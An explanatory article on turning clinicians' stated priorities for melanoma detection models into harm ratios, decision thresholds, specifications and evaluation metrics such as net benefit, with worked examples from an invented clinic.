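# Turning clinicians' stated priorities into metrics, losses and training choices for medical AI models

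## What clinicians ask for and what developers can set

Medical image models learn to recognise a disease from example images labelled with a diagnosis. Clinicians know what such a model should be good at, but they express it as a priority in ordinary language. Developers can only set numbers and rules, such as the quantity that training reduces, the measure used to compare candidate models, and the cut-off above which the model raises an alarm. Translating the priority into these settings is a separate step of development, and if developers get it wrong, a model can score well on every measure without doing what clinicians asked for.

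Detecting melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, makes a good test case because the priority seems plain. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Hauke and colleagues (2026) gave two requests, phrased as a clinician would phrase them, to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code with little supervision. The first was for help diagnosing skin lesions and included the instruction "Priority should be given to melanoma." The second was for help telling melanoma from nevus, the common mole, and ended with "Please try your best to not miss a single case."

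Neither request specifies a number. The first led to a model that sorts images into eight diagnoses. Giving melanoma priority could mean that the model should find a larger share of melanomas than of other lesions, or only that melanoma results should decide between two models that otherwise tie. The second request seems stricter. Taken literally, it requires a model that finds 100% of melanomas. A model can do that by labeling every lesion a melanoma, but the clinician would then have to remove them all. "Try your best" suggests that nobody wants this, but a developer still cannot tell from it how many harmless lesions the clinician would be willing to remove to find one more melanoma.

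### Two errors of unequal weight

A melanoma detection model can miss a melanoma by calling it harmless, or it can flag a harmless lesion, which a doctor then biopsies unnecessarily.

Clinicians fear missing a melanoma because survival falls sharply once it spreads. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* puts five-year relative survival in the United States at 100.0% for melanoma that has not spread, 76.0% once it has reached the regional lymph nodes and 34.0% once it has spread to distant parts of the body, based on data from 2016 to 2022. Relative survival compares patients with similar people who do not have the cancer, so 76% means that patients are about 76% as likely as those people to live another five years.

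The gap between 100% and 34% does not measure the harm of missing a melanoma, because many missed melanomas will not have spread by the time someone finds them, and because comparisons of survival by stage have weaknesses. *Skin Cancer* (Henrikson, Ivlev and colleagues, 2023), a review of screening evidence for the US Preventive Services Task Force, describes two. Early detection makes survival after diagnosis look longer even if the patient dies on the same day as they would have otherwise (lead-time bias). Screening also finds some cancers that would never have been noticed in the patient's lifetime (overdiagnosis), and these patients count as survivors. Early results can also mislead, as in a German screening pilot where melanoma mortality appeared 49% lower than in surrounding regions after five years, but ten-year data suggested no benefit.

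More direct evidence comes from patients whose doctors first mistook their melanoma for something else. Garbe, Keim and colleagues (2026), in *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis*, followed 9,063 patients in a German registry and identified 206 such cases. The correct diagnosis came a median of 24 months late. Ten-year melanoma-specific survival was 62.1% in these patients, compared with 85.0% in those diagnosed correctly at first. The misdiagnosed patients lost an average of 8.2 or 6.9 years of life, depending on the method of calculation. Their risk of dying from melanoma was still about twice as high after adjustment for age, sex and whether the tumour was on a hand or foot.

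Only about half of these cases resemble an image model's error. In 100 of them, a pathologist misread tissue that a surgeon had already removed. In the other 106, a doctor looked at the lesion and decided against a biopsy, as a clinic would after a model wrongly cleared it. Of those 106 melanomas, 60 were on the hands or feet, most often under a nail. The years lost averaged 17.6 in patients aged 45 or younger and 2.8 in those over 65, so a single figure for the harm of a miss averages over very different patients. That figure is probably also too high, because a wrong diagnosis generally comes to light only when the lesion changes or the cancer returns, and misses that never cause trouble are not counted.

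An unneeded biopsy does far less damage. *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background* (Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues, 2024) lists anxiety, infection, poor wound healing and nerve damage among the possible consequences. It is hard to say how often these harms last, because Henrikson and colleagues found only two small studies. In one, patients rated 4 of 56 biopsy sites as cosmetically poor after six months. In the other, 187 people who had been screened scored in the normal range for anxiety and depression five and eight months later.

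Unneeded biopsies are a minor harm individually, but they are common. Dermatologists track them by dividing the total number of biopsies by the number of melanomas found. *Meta-Analysis of Number Needed to Treat for Diagnosis of Melanoma* (Petty, Ackerson and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 papers covering 398,549 biopsies and found 9.7 biopsies per melanoma overall, with 22.6 in primary care, 9.6 among dermatologists and 5.9 among specialists in pigmented lesions. At the dermatologists' rate, about nine biopsies in ten find no melanoma. Individual reports vary much more widely, from 2.2 to 287 in the review *Evaluation of the Number-Needed-to-Biopsy Metric for the Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanoma* (Nelson, Swetter and colleagues, 2019). *Implementation of Total Body Photography for Skin Cancer Early Detection* gives a more recent figure of 8.4 for a British hospital network between 2016 and 2024.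 Population screening needs many more procedures per melanoma. *Clinical Perspective of 3D Total Body Photography for Early Detection* cites 20 to 55 excisions per melanoma in the German pilot.

Part of this spread reflects differences in the patients doctors see. Schreieder and colleagues counted 22.3 excisions per melanoma for dermatologists in private offices and 8.0 for those at a university clinic, which sees patients whom other doctors have already selected. The ratio also counts only the melanomas that doctors found, so a clinic that removed only the most obvious tumours would have an excellent ratio even though it missed many melanomas.

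The harm ratio is the number of unneeded biopsies judged to be as bad as one missed melanoma. Setting it is a judgement, and published values differ. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* uses 19 in a worked example, while a cost estimate that Petty and colleagues cite would justify 170.

### From a score to a decision

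A hypothetical clinic photographs 10,000 skin lesions, of which 200 are melanomas and 9,800 are harmless. A model gives each lesion a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious lesions. The developer sets a threshold, and the clinic biopsies every lesion that scores above it.

Each lesion then has one of four outcomes. A flagged melanoma is a true positive and an unflagged one a false negative, or miss. A flagged harmless lesion is a false positive and leads to an unneeded biopsy; a harmless lesion that the model leaves alone is a true negative. Two proportions summarise these counts:

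- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of melanomas that the model flags.
- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives), the share of harmless lesions that it leaves alone.

Suppose at one threshold the model flags 160 of the 200 melanomas and does not flag 8,820 of the 9,800 harmless lesions. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. That pair of values is the model's operating point.

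Prevalence, the share of all lesions that are melanomas, is 2% in this clinic. When prevalence is this low, even a specificity of 90% can lead to too many unneeded biopsies. One tenth of the 9,800 lesions that aren't melanomas is 980, six times the number of melanomas found. Prevalence also depends on how lesions were selected for a dataset. Nelson and colleagues report melanoma in about 4% of biopsies where studies counted all skin tumours, but in 12% where a doctor had suspected melanoma. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups would produce many more false alarms per melanoma in the first group.

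Lowering the threshold flags more melanomas and more harmless lesions, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the melanoma-versus-nevus request, Zhao and colleagues report a final AUC of 0.94, so the model scores the melanoma higher in about 94 of 100 melanoma-nevus pairs.

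A model can rank lesions correctly even if its scores are not true probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, about 5 in 100 lesions that score 0.05 turn out to be melanomas. Calibration matters to a clinician who reads the score as a risk, and halving every score would ruin it without changing the AUC.

Training adjusts the model step by step to reduce another quantity, the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label on each example. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives a melanoma a 0.9 probability of being melanoma, that example adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the example adds about 2.3.

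Developers divide their images into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models and to make choices such as the threshold. They reserve the test set for a final estimate of performance, because repeated choices based on the same images favour models that happen to suit those images. Zhao and colleagues gave the coding agent no access to their test sets and used them only after development ended.

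### Where a priority can enter

Zhao and colleagues name as a key assumption of their approach that a clinician's request can be mapped reliably onto metrics, losses, sampling strategies and criteria for selecting a model, a job that they give to the coding agent instead of a human developer. The label and the threshold belong on the list as well, which gives five places where "do not miss melanomas" can change the development of a model, whether a person or an agent does the work:

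- Label: whoever decides whether a borderline lesion counts as melanoma also decides what counts as a miss.
- Training examples: a developer can show the model more melanomas, or more of the kinds that doctors overlook, such as those under a nail.
- Loss: an error on a melanoma can add more to the loss than an error on a mole, so that training works harder to avoid it.
- Primary metric: the single number by which developers prefer one candidate model to another determines which candidate survives.
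- Threshold: moving it trades misses against unneeded biopsies in a finished model, without retraining.

In practice, developers leave most of these places unused. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) observe in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* that training usually ignores the preferences of doctors and patients, or at best includes them through thresholds and cost-sensitive learning, which counts some errors more than others.

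### Three operating points

The invented clinic can choose among three thresholds for the same model. Point A is the threshold described above, and points B and C are lower.

| Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas found | Misses | Unneeded biopsies | Biopsies per melanoma found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 7.1 |
| B | 95% | 70% | 190 | 10 | 2,940 | 16.5 |
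| C | 99% | 30% | 198 | 2 | 6,860 | 35.6 |

All three points lie on the same ROC curve, so AUC cannot be used to choose between them. Comparing them with current practice does not determine the choice either. Point A needs slightly fewer biopsies per melanoma than the average dermatologist in the pooled studies, B falls between dermatologists and primary care, and even C is within the range of the German screening pilot.

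The number of unneeded biopsies for each additional melanoma found rises steeply from A to C. Going from A to B finds 30 more melanomas but adds 1,960 unneeded biopsies, or about 65 per melanoma. Going from B to C finds another 8 but adds 3,920 unneeded biopsies, or 490 per melanoma.

If "do not miss melanomas" means maximising sensitivity, C is the best of these points, but it still misses two melanomas, and the same reasoning would justify a biopsy of all 10,000 lesions. Barata and colleagues consider sensitivity inadequate as the only yardstick, because low specificity leads to invasive procedures, anxiety and wasted resources. A developer who accepts this has a reason to stop somewhere before the end of the curve, but cannot work out where from the clinician's request.

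## Writing the request down as a checkable specification

The developer has to get the missing number from the clinician. Clinicians rarely think of their priorities as numbers, so a developer will usually learn more by asking about patients, lesions and workload than by asking for a target sensitivity. The developer then writes the answers into a specification, a version of the request precise enough for someone else to check the finished model against.

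### Questions to put to the clinician

The clinician should first define what counts as a melanoma. A clinician may or may not consider it a miss to overlook a melanoma in situ, which has not yet grown beyond the outermost layer of the skin. Pathologists also disagree about borderline lesions, so the specification should state whose diagnosis counts.

Developers also need to know whether the model is for patients who walk into a general practice or those whom another doctor has already referred. They should ask about unusual body sites too, because a model that excluded hands and feet would not help with many of the melanomas that doctors overlooked in the German registry study.

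The priority can apply to images, lesions or patients, and a model's measured performance can differ greatly between them. If a model flags 10% of harmless lesions and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of a patient's 40 harmless moles is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%, so almost every such patient would have at least one unneeded biopsy. Under the same assumption, a model that flags 80% of melanoma images would catch 96% of melanomas if the clinic took two photographs of each and acted on either flag. Errors on two photographs of the same lesion tend to coincide, so the real gain would be smaller.

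The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the flag. The patient gets a scar if the flag leads straight to a biopsy, but only an extra appointment if a dermatologist looks at the lesion first. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, an article on AI in women's reproductive health, says a threshold should specify what happens above and below it, the acceptable burden of false positives and false negatives, how often to repeat the test, and whether the action is reversible. Repeat testing could make a large difference for melanoma. If the clinic photographs a wrongly cleared mole again after three months and the model flags it then, the delay is three months instead of the two years typical in the German registry.

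The harm from a melanoma the model misses also depends on whether the clinician consults the model before or after deciding. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Some thought of AI as an expert guide to consult before deciding. Experienced clinicians typically relied on their own judgement and used AI to check a decision they had already made, or as a second opinion in the few cases they could not resolve. If the model comes first and clears a melanoma, the lesion might never be examined again. If it comes second, the patient is harmed only when the clinician also overlooks the melanoma or decides against a biopsy because of the model's output.

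Capacity is usually easier to establish. It covers how many biopsies the clinic can do in a week and how many its pathologists can read. The clinician should then say which errors are worse, including which misses are worse than others. Younger patients lose more years of life to a wrong diagnosis, so a clinician may want misses in that group to count for more.

The developer needs somewhere to record these answers. The coding agent that Zhao and colleagues tested may discuss the patients, the outcome definition, the origin of the labels and the intended use with the clinician before it starts. It then fills in a form with a free-text field for "risk preference", where one suggested entry is "prioritize sensitivity", and a field for a single primary metric. The form has no field for a harm ratio, a minimum sensitivity or a limit on false alarms. An agent could therefore complete it correctly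 for a request to "not miss a single case" even if nobody had decided how many unneeded biopsies are acceptable to detect one more melanoma.

### Three formal versions of the request

A developer can turn "do not miss melanomas" into a rule for choosing a threshold in three ways:

- Harm ratio: choose the threshold with the smallest total harm, where total harm = r × misses + unneeded biopsies.
- Sensitivity floor: among the thresholds with a sensitivity of at least, say, 95%, choose the one with the highest specificity.
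- Cap on referrals: among the thresholds that flag at most, say, 3,200 of 10,000 lesions, choose the one with the highest sensitivity.

A harm ratio suits a clinic that can weigh the two errors against each other and can perform however many biopsies result. Because it specifies the relative harm of a miss, it still applies when developers improve the model or the clinic's patients change. However, it doesn't guarantee a particular workload or sensitivity. With a poor model, minimizing total harm may still leave many misses.

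A sensitivity floor suits a clinic that has to match an outside standard, such as its own dermatologists' sensitivity, or that would refuse to use a model below a certain sensitivity whatever its other merits. The floor does not limit the number of unneeded biopsies. If the invented clinic sets its floor at 99%, it has to accept point C, with 6,860 unneeded biopsies, more than twice as many as at a floor of 95%. A much worse model, with 99% sensitivity but only 5% specificity, would also meet the floor.

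A cap suits a service with fixed capacity, or a model that must not disturb routine work. One clinician in the study by Zhao and colleagues wanted a second reader for chest X-rays that would point out a small collapsed lung while limiting unnecessary alerts. The agent made a "quiet" threshold the default, which reduced false alerts from 3.65% to 1.71% of normal lung tips in the internal test data. A cap does not limit the number of misses. And if the clinic hires another surgeon and raises the cap, the rule will fill the extra places whether or not those biopsies are worthwhile.

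### The decision rule

A harm ratio also tells the clinic what to do with an individual lesion. Suppose the lesion has a probability p of being a melanoma, and measure all harm in unneeded biopsies, so that a miss counts as r. Leaving the lesion alone has an expected harm of r × p. Cutting it out has an expected harm of 1 − p, because the biopsy is unneeded only if the lesion is harmless. The clinic should therefore biopsy when

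r × p > 1 − p

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + r) > 1, so the rule becomes

p > 1 / (1 + r)

A ratio of 19 gives a threshold of 1/20, or 5%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%. At thresholds this low, the clinic should biopsy many lesions that are probably harmless. The rule assumes that p is a true probability, so it needs a well-calibrated model.

Doctors used this reasoning long before there were medical image models. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, describe a 1975 article in which Pauker and Kassirer considered whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer defined the benefit of treatment as the difference it makes to someone who is ill, and its cost as the difference it makes to someone who is not. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease, p, exceeds cost / (cost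 + benefit), which equals 1 / (1 + r) if r is the benefit divided by the cost. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first, which requires two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats at once above the higher one. A skin clinic needs two thresholds for the same reason if it has a middle option, such as photographing the lesion again in three months.

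Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for classifiers in general. He assigned a cost to each of the four outcomes and showed that only one number matters for the decision. In the terms used here, that number is

r = (cost of a false negative − cost of a true positive) / (cost of a false positive − cost of a true negative)

Problems with several diagnoses or treatments need more than one number, and experts then have to fill in a whole table of values.

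Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. His example is the cost table for a public dataset of German loan applicants. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Clinicians can easily make a similar mistake with melanoma. In the German registry, ten-year melanoma-specific survival was 23 percentage points lower after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, and the harm of a miss is at most that gap. A clinician who bases r on the roughly 38% of misdiagnosed patients who died of melanoma will set it too high, because some of them would have died even with a prompt diagnosis.

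The rule also shows why "never miss one", taken literally, leads to a biopsy of every lesion. If no number of unneeded biopsies is as bad as one miss, then r is infinite and the threshold is zero, and image models almost never give a lesion a probability of exactly zero.

A sensitivity floor of 100% does not solve the problem. The developer could meet this floor by setting the threshold just below the lowest score among the 200 known melanomas, but the next melanoma might score lower. Detecting all 200 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

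### Exchange rates between operating points

Most clinicians cannot state their harm ratio, but they can choose between two sets of consequences. The table gives the exchange rate for each step in the invented clinic, including a final step from point C to biopsying every lesion.

| Step | Additional melanomas found | Additional unneeded biopsies | Unneeded biopsies per additional melanoma | Melanomas among the additional lesions biopsied |
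|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 1,960 | 65 | 1.5% |
| B to C | 8 | 3,920 | 490 | 0.2% |
| C to every lesion | 2 | 2,940 | 1,470 | 0.07% |

The last column connects the table to the decision rule, because 1 / (1 + 65) is 1.5% and 1 / (1 + 490) is 0.2%. A clinician who prefers B to A has a harm ratio of at least 65, and one who prefers B to C has a ratio of at most 490. With the ratio of 19 from the published worked example, the clinic would stay at A. With a ratio of 99, or the 170 from the published cost estimate, it would move to B.

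The developer can narrow the range by asking about a number in between, such as whether the clinician would cut out 180 harmless lesions to find one more melanoma. If the clinician says yes, the ratio lies between 180 and 490, and if not, between 65 and 180. After one more such question, the top of the range is less than twice the bottom.

Developers should not use the number of biopsies per melanoma that a clinician finds acceptable as the harm ratio, because that number is an average. At point B the clinic does 16.5 biopsies for each melanoma it finds, which may sound reasonable to someone used to 10 or 20. But that average includes the obvious melanomas, which the model finds with almost no unneeded biopsies. The last 30 melanomas require 65 unneeded biopsies each, so a clinician whose harm ratio really was 16 should stay at A.

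*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a similar method, in which developers show the clinical team the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at several thresholds, and the team picks one. Some of these thresholds correspond to two or three alerts per true case, which is again an average. Another comes from Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In the invented clinic, one point of sensitivity is 2 melanomas and one point of specificity is 98 harmless lesions, so using the index there implicitly adopts a harm ratio of 49.

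Exchange rates also show how the three formal versions can lead to different choices. The clinic chooses B with a harm ratio of 99, a floor of 95% or a cap of 3,200 biopsies (B requires 3,130). Suppose the clinic then sees only lesions that another doctor has found suspicious, and prevalence rises from 2% to 12%. The next table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed at each point, although in practice they would probably change too.

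| Operating point | Melanomas found (of 1,200) | Unneeded biopsies | Total biopsies | Unneeded biopsies per additional melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 | 880 | 1,840 | |
| B | 1,140 | 2,640 | 3,780 | 10 |
| C | 1,188 | 6,160 | 7,348 | 73 |

At a harm ratio of 99, moving to C is now worthwhile, but the floor still leads to B. The cap rules out B and leaves the clinic at A, where it misses 240 melanomas.

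### What patients and professionals choose

Researchers measure such trade-offs with discrete choice experiments, in which participants repeatedly choose between hypothetical tests that differ in a few features. From these choices, the researchers work out how much of one feature people would give up for another.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* comes closest to eliciting a harm ratio. In this experiment, 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals chose between standard CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, and an enhanced version with 10 percentage points more sensitivity but lower specificity. To find more cancers, participants accepted a median drop in specificity of 45 points. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that amounts to 2,250 additional false positives for each additional cancer. To find more polyps, which are growths that may later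 become cancer, they accepted a drop of 15 points, or 6 false positives per polyp at a prevalence of 25%. (The figure is 4.5 if the drop applies only to people without polyps.)

For cancer, patients accepted a median drop in specificity of 85 points, compared with 25 for professionals. By the same calculation, that is 4,250 false positives per cancer against 1,250. A quarter of the participants did not trade at all in the cancer scenario. Many of them probably wanted the more sensitive test however many false positives it produced, since the upper quartile of accepted drops lies beyond 85 points.

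In the invented clinic, a harm ratio of 2,250 would justify a biopsy of every lesion, and a ratio of 1,250 would lead to point C. Developers should not use either figure for melanoma, because the diseases and the follow-up procedures differ. The ratios also depend heavily on prevalence. If 2% of people had bowel cancer instead of 0.2%, the same 45-point drop would have meant about 225 false positives per cancer. Participants might still have made the same choices, so some of them may have been judging percentages rather than numbers of people. Developers who put such choices to clinicians should state them as counts out of the same total.

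Other experiments show which harms people want to weigh. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, 100 people ranked thirteen features of a screening test, and four stood out: false positives, false negatives, deaths from the cancer, and overdiagnosis. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) also treated overdiagnosis as a separate harm when they asked two samples of the British public to compare screened and unscreened populations. The harm ratio r has no separate term for overdiagnosis. If some of the melanomas that a model finds would never have troubled the patient, finding an average melanoma is worth less, and the clinician should set r lower.

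People's answers to a questionnaire may not match what they would do when facing an actual biopsy or cancer. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, which covers experiments with general practitioners and the public in England, lists this mismatch, called hypothetical bias, as a limitation. For melanoma, even hypothetical answers are hard to find. *What determines patient preferences for treating low risk basal cell carcinoma* (Tinelli, Ozolins and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 183 people with a different skin cancer and asked them to choose between surgery and a cream. A clinic that wants a harm ratio for melanoma probably has to elicit its own for now.

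### Whose preferences count

If patients accept more than three times as many false positives as professionals do, it matters a great deal whom the developer asks. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argued that medical AI threatens shared decision-making when its value judgements are fixed and covert. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how long patients would survive, although some patients care more about other things. She called for "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's values determine the ranking. She did not think it enough for a doctor to bring up the patient's wishes after the system has ranked the treatments.

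The same argument applies to a built-in melanoma threshold. If a lesion has a 1% probability of melanoma, a patient with a harm ratio of 200 should have it removed, because their threshold is 0.5%, while a patient with a ratio of 19 should leave it alone. A model that reports only "flag" or "no flag" treats both patients alike. If the model reports the probability instead, the patient and clinician can decide together. A questionnaire could also turn a patient's attitude to risk into a personal threshold, much as financial advisers use them to profile investors.

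McDougall's article led to an exchange with Ezio Di Nucci, which *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits. One objection to her argument is that a system giving evidence-based advice has not made a decision, and the doctor and patient can still weigh the advice themselves. This objection is stronger for a system that lists treatments than for one that flags melanomas, because a patient whose lesion isn't flagged may never learn that there was anything to decide.

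*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* raises a different concern, that designers who build ethical values into an algorithm take over deliberation that belongs to doctors, including how to distribute false positives and false negatives. Doctors might then believe that no further ethical thought is needed. This concern would apply to a personal threshold calculated by software as well as to a fixed one. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* is more favourable, arguing that evaluating a model forces people to state values that medical professionals might otherwise have left implicit or kept to themselves. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* reports a proposal that could help with this, which is to test models on value-laden cases and publish labels showing whose choices they resemble, since a model may agree with most insurers but disagree with most patients.

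Personal thresholds also have practical problems. Patients' answers can depend on how the questions are worded, many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, and some have no preference, so the clinic still needs a default. Biopsy appointments are also limited, and a patient with a very high harm ratio takes up places that could have gone to people with more suspicious lesions, so the clinic has a reason to set some limits for everyone.

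Developers need an agreed ratio, or at least a range, because they choose the loss and the primary metric before the first patient arrives. They can leave the threshold adjustable if the model reports well-calibrated probabilities. The clinic still has to decide whose preferences determine the default threshold, and it should record who made that decision.

### A filled-in specification

The invented clinic's specification could fit on one page. A threshold must satisfy both the floor and the cap, and the harm ratio determines the choice among those that do. On the original 10,000 lesions, point B meets every numerical requirement.

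| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clinician request | "Do not miss melanomas." |
| What counts as a melanoma | Invasive melanoma and melanoma in situ, as diagnosed by a pathologist. A second pathologist reviews borderline lesions, and the two agree on a label. |
| Patients | Adults who attend the clinic with a pigmented lesion, including lesions on palms, soles and nails. Expected prevalence is 2%. |
| Unit | One lesion. If there are several photographs, the highest score counts. |
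| After a flag | Biopsy within two weeks. |
| Without a flag | New photograph after three months. |
| Harm ratio | r = 99. In paired choices, the lead dermatologist preferred B to A and refused 180 unneeded biopsies for one more melanoma, so r lies between 65 and 180. |
| Default threshold | Biopsy if the probability of melanoma is above 1%. |
| Sensitivity floor | At least 95% on a test set with 200 or more melanomas, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 90% or higher. |
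| Cap | At most 3,200 biopsies per 10,000 lesions. |
| If the limits conflict | Developers report the available operating points to the clinic, which decides whether to relax a limit or reject the model. |
| Errors to report separately | Misses of invasive melanoma, misses in patients aged 45 or younger, and misses on hands and feet. |
| Comparing candidate models | By a measure that uses the same harm ratio, such as net benefit. |
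| Output | The flag and a calibrated probability, so that a patient and clinician can depart from the default. |
| Who set the values | The lead dermatologist, after discussion with a panel of patients. |
| Review | Every year, and whenever prevalence, capacity or the action after a flag changes. |

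## Choosing metrics that measure the stated priority

Under the invented clinic's specification, developers must compare candidate models by a measure that uses the clinic's harm ratio of 99. Most standard metrics have no setting for a harm ratio, but each still gives misses and unneeded biopsies some relative weight. A developer who picks a metric adopts that weight, knowingly or not. Developers can see the effect of these weights by treating the clinic's three operating points as candidate models and checking which one each metric ranks first.

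### Metrics at a single threshold

Three common metrics summarise the errors at one threshold:

- Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all lesions.
- Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.
- F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity), where precision is the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas. F1 sets β to 1, and a higher β gives sensitivity more weight.

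| Metric | A | B | C | Biopsy nothing | Biopsy everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.898 | 0.705 | 0.314 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.239 | 0.114 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.039 |
| F2 | 0.412 | 0.242 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.093 |

The clinic chose B, but none of these metrics ranks B first. Accuracy matches the clinic's priority least because it treats a miss and an unneeded biopsy as equally bad (a harm ratio of 1), so a model that never flags anything scores higher than all three points.

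Balanced accuracy avoids that result. It always ranks models in the same order as Youden's index, so it implies the same harm ratio, which equals the number of harmless lesions per melanoma (49 in this clinic). The implied ratio is about 7 in a dataset with 12% melanomas and 1 in a dataset with 50%, so the people who collected the images set it unintentionally. Balanced accuracy fits the harm-ratio version of the request only if the clinic's harm ratio happens to match the implied one.

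F-beta fits none of the three formal versions, and its adjustable weight, β, is not a harm ratio. Flagging one more lesion raises F-beta if the lesion's probability of melanoma is above F-beta / (1 + β²). At point A, F1 is 0.239, so the cut-off is about 12%, which corresponds to a harm ratio of about 7. For a much better model with an F1 of 0.8, the cut-off is 40% and the ratio is 1.5. The weight on misses therefore shrinks as the model improves, even if clinicians' views on the harm of a missed melanoma stay the same. β would have to be about 7 before B scored higher than A.

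### Metrics that cover many thresholds

AUC measures how well a model ranks melanomas above harmless lesions, and it doesn't depend on prevalence. It doesn't fit any formal version of the request either, because it averages over every threshold, including many that the clinic would never use. ROC curves can also cross. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two curves whose AUCs are 0.96 and 0.90. Where specificity exceeds 90%, the second curve scores higher, 0.82 to 0.77, so a service that needed high specificity would do better with the second model.

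The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (called recall in machine learning). Developers often use the area under it (AUPRC), or an approximation called average precision, when the disease is rare. Random scoring gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.02 in the invented clinic. AUPRC values from datasets with different prevalence are not comparable. At point B, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 6% of flagged lesions are melanomas when prevalence is 2%, and 30% when it is 12%. AUPRC also gives little weight to the melanomas the clinician is worried about. Precision is normally highest for the most obvious tumours and falls as the threshold drops, so more than 80% of the area comes from thresholds that miss at least a fifth of melanomas.

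Two other metrics fix either sensitivity or specificity and measure the other. Specificity at a fixed sensitivity suits a priority stated as a minimum sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 95%, the invented model has a specificity of 70%. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity roughly suits a cap on referrals, because almost all flags are false positives when melanoma is rare. At a specificity of 90%, the model has a sensitivity of 80%. Both metrics are easy to explain to a clinician, but they can be unstable. With 200 melanomas, specificity at 95% sensitivity depends on the scores of the ten or so lowest-scoring melanomas, so a few unusual photographs can change it.

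Partial AUC is a compromise that averages performance over a limited range of sensitivity or specificity. It suits a clinic that knows roughly where its floor or cap will be but has not chosen the exact value.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is the metric that fits a harm ratio:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of lesions, and t is the threshold probability. Because t = 1/(1 + r), the weight t/(1 − t) equals 1/r, so r unneeded biopsies cancel out one melanoma found. At point A with r = 19, the calculation is 160/10,000 − 980/10,000 × 1/19, or 0.0160 − 0.0052 = 0.0108.

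| Harm ratio | A | B | C | Biopsy nothing | Biopsy everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.0108 | 0.0035 | −0.0163 | 0 | −0.0316 |
| 99 | 0.0150 | 0.0160 | 0.0129 | 0 | 0.0101 |

The ranking of the operating points depends on the harm ratio. At a ratio of 19, A is best and C does more harm than doing no biopsies. At 99, B is best. A and B switch order at a ratio of 65, which is the exchange rate between them. Ranking operating points by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by the total harm in the specification, because net benefit equals the prevalence minus total harm / (r × n).

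A net benefit of 0.0160 is equivalent to finding 160 melanomas per 10,000 lesions with no unneeded biopsies. At a ratio of 99, B's advantage over A is equivalent to finding about 10 more melanomas per 10,000 lesions. In a sample with 200 melanomas, a rough 95% interval for this difference runs from 0 to 20, so developers need a large validation set to tell such candidates apart.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider a model clinically useful only if its net benefit exceeds that of treating everyone and that of treating no one. If clinicians disagree about the ratio, developers can plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. In the invented clinic, the dermatologist's answers left a range of 65 to 180, and B ranks first throughout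 that range.

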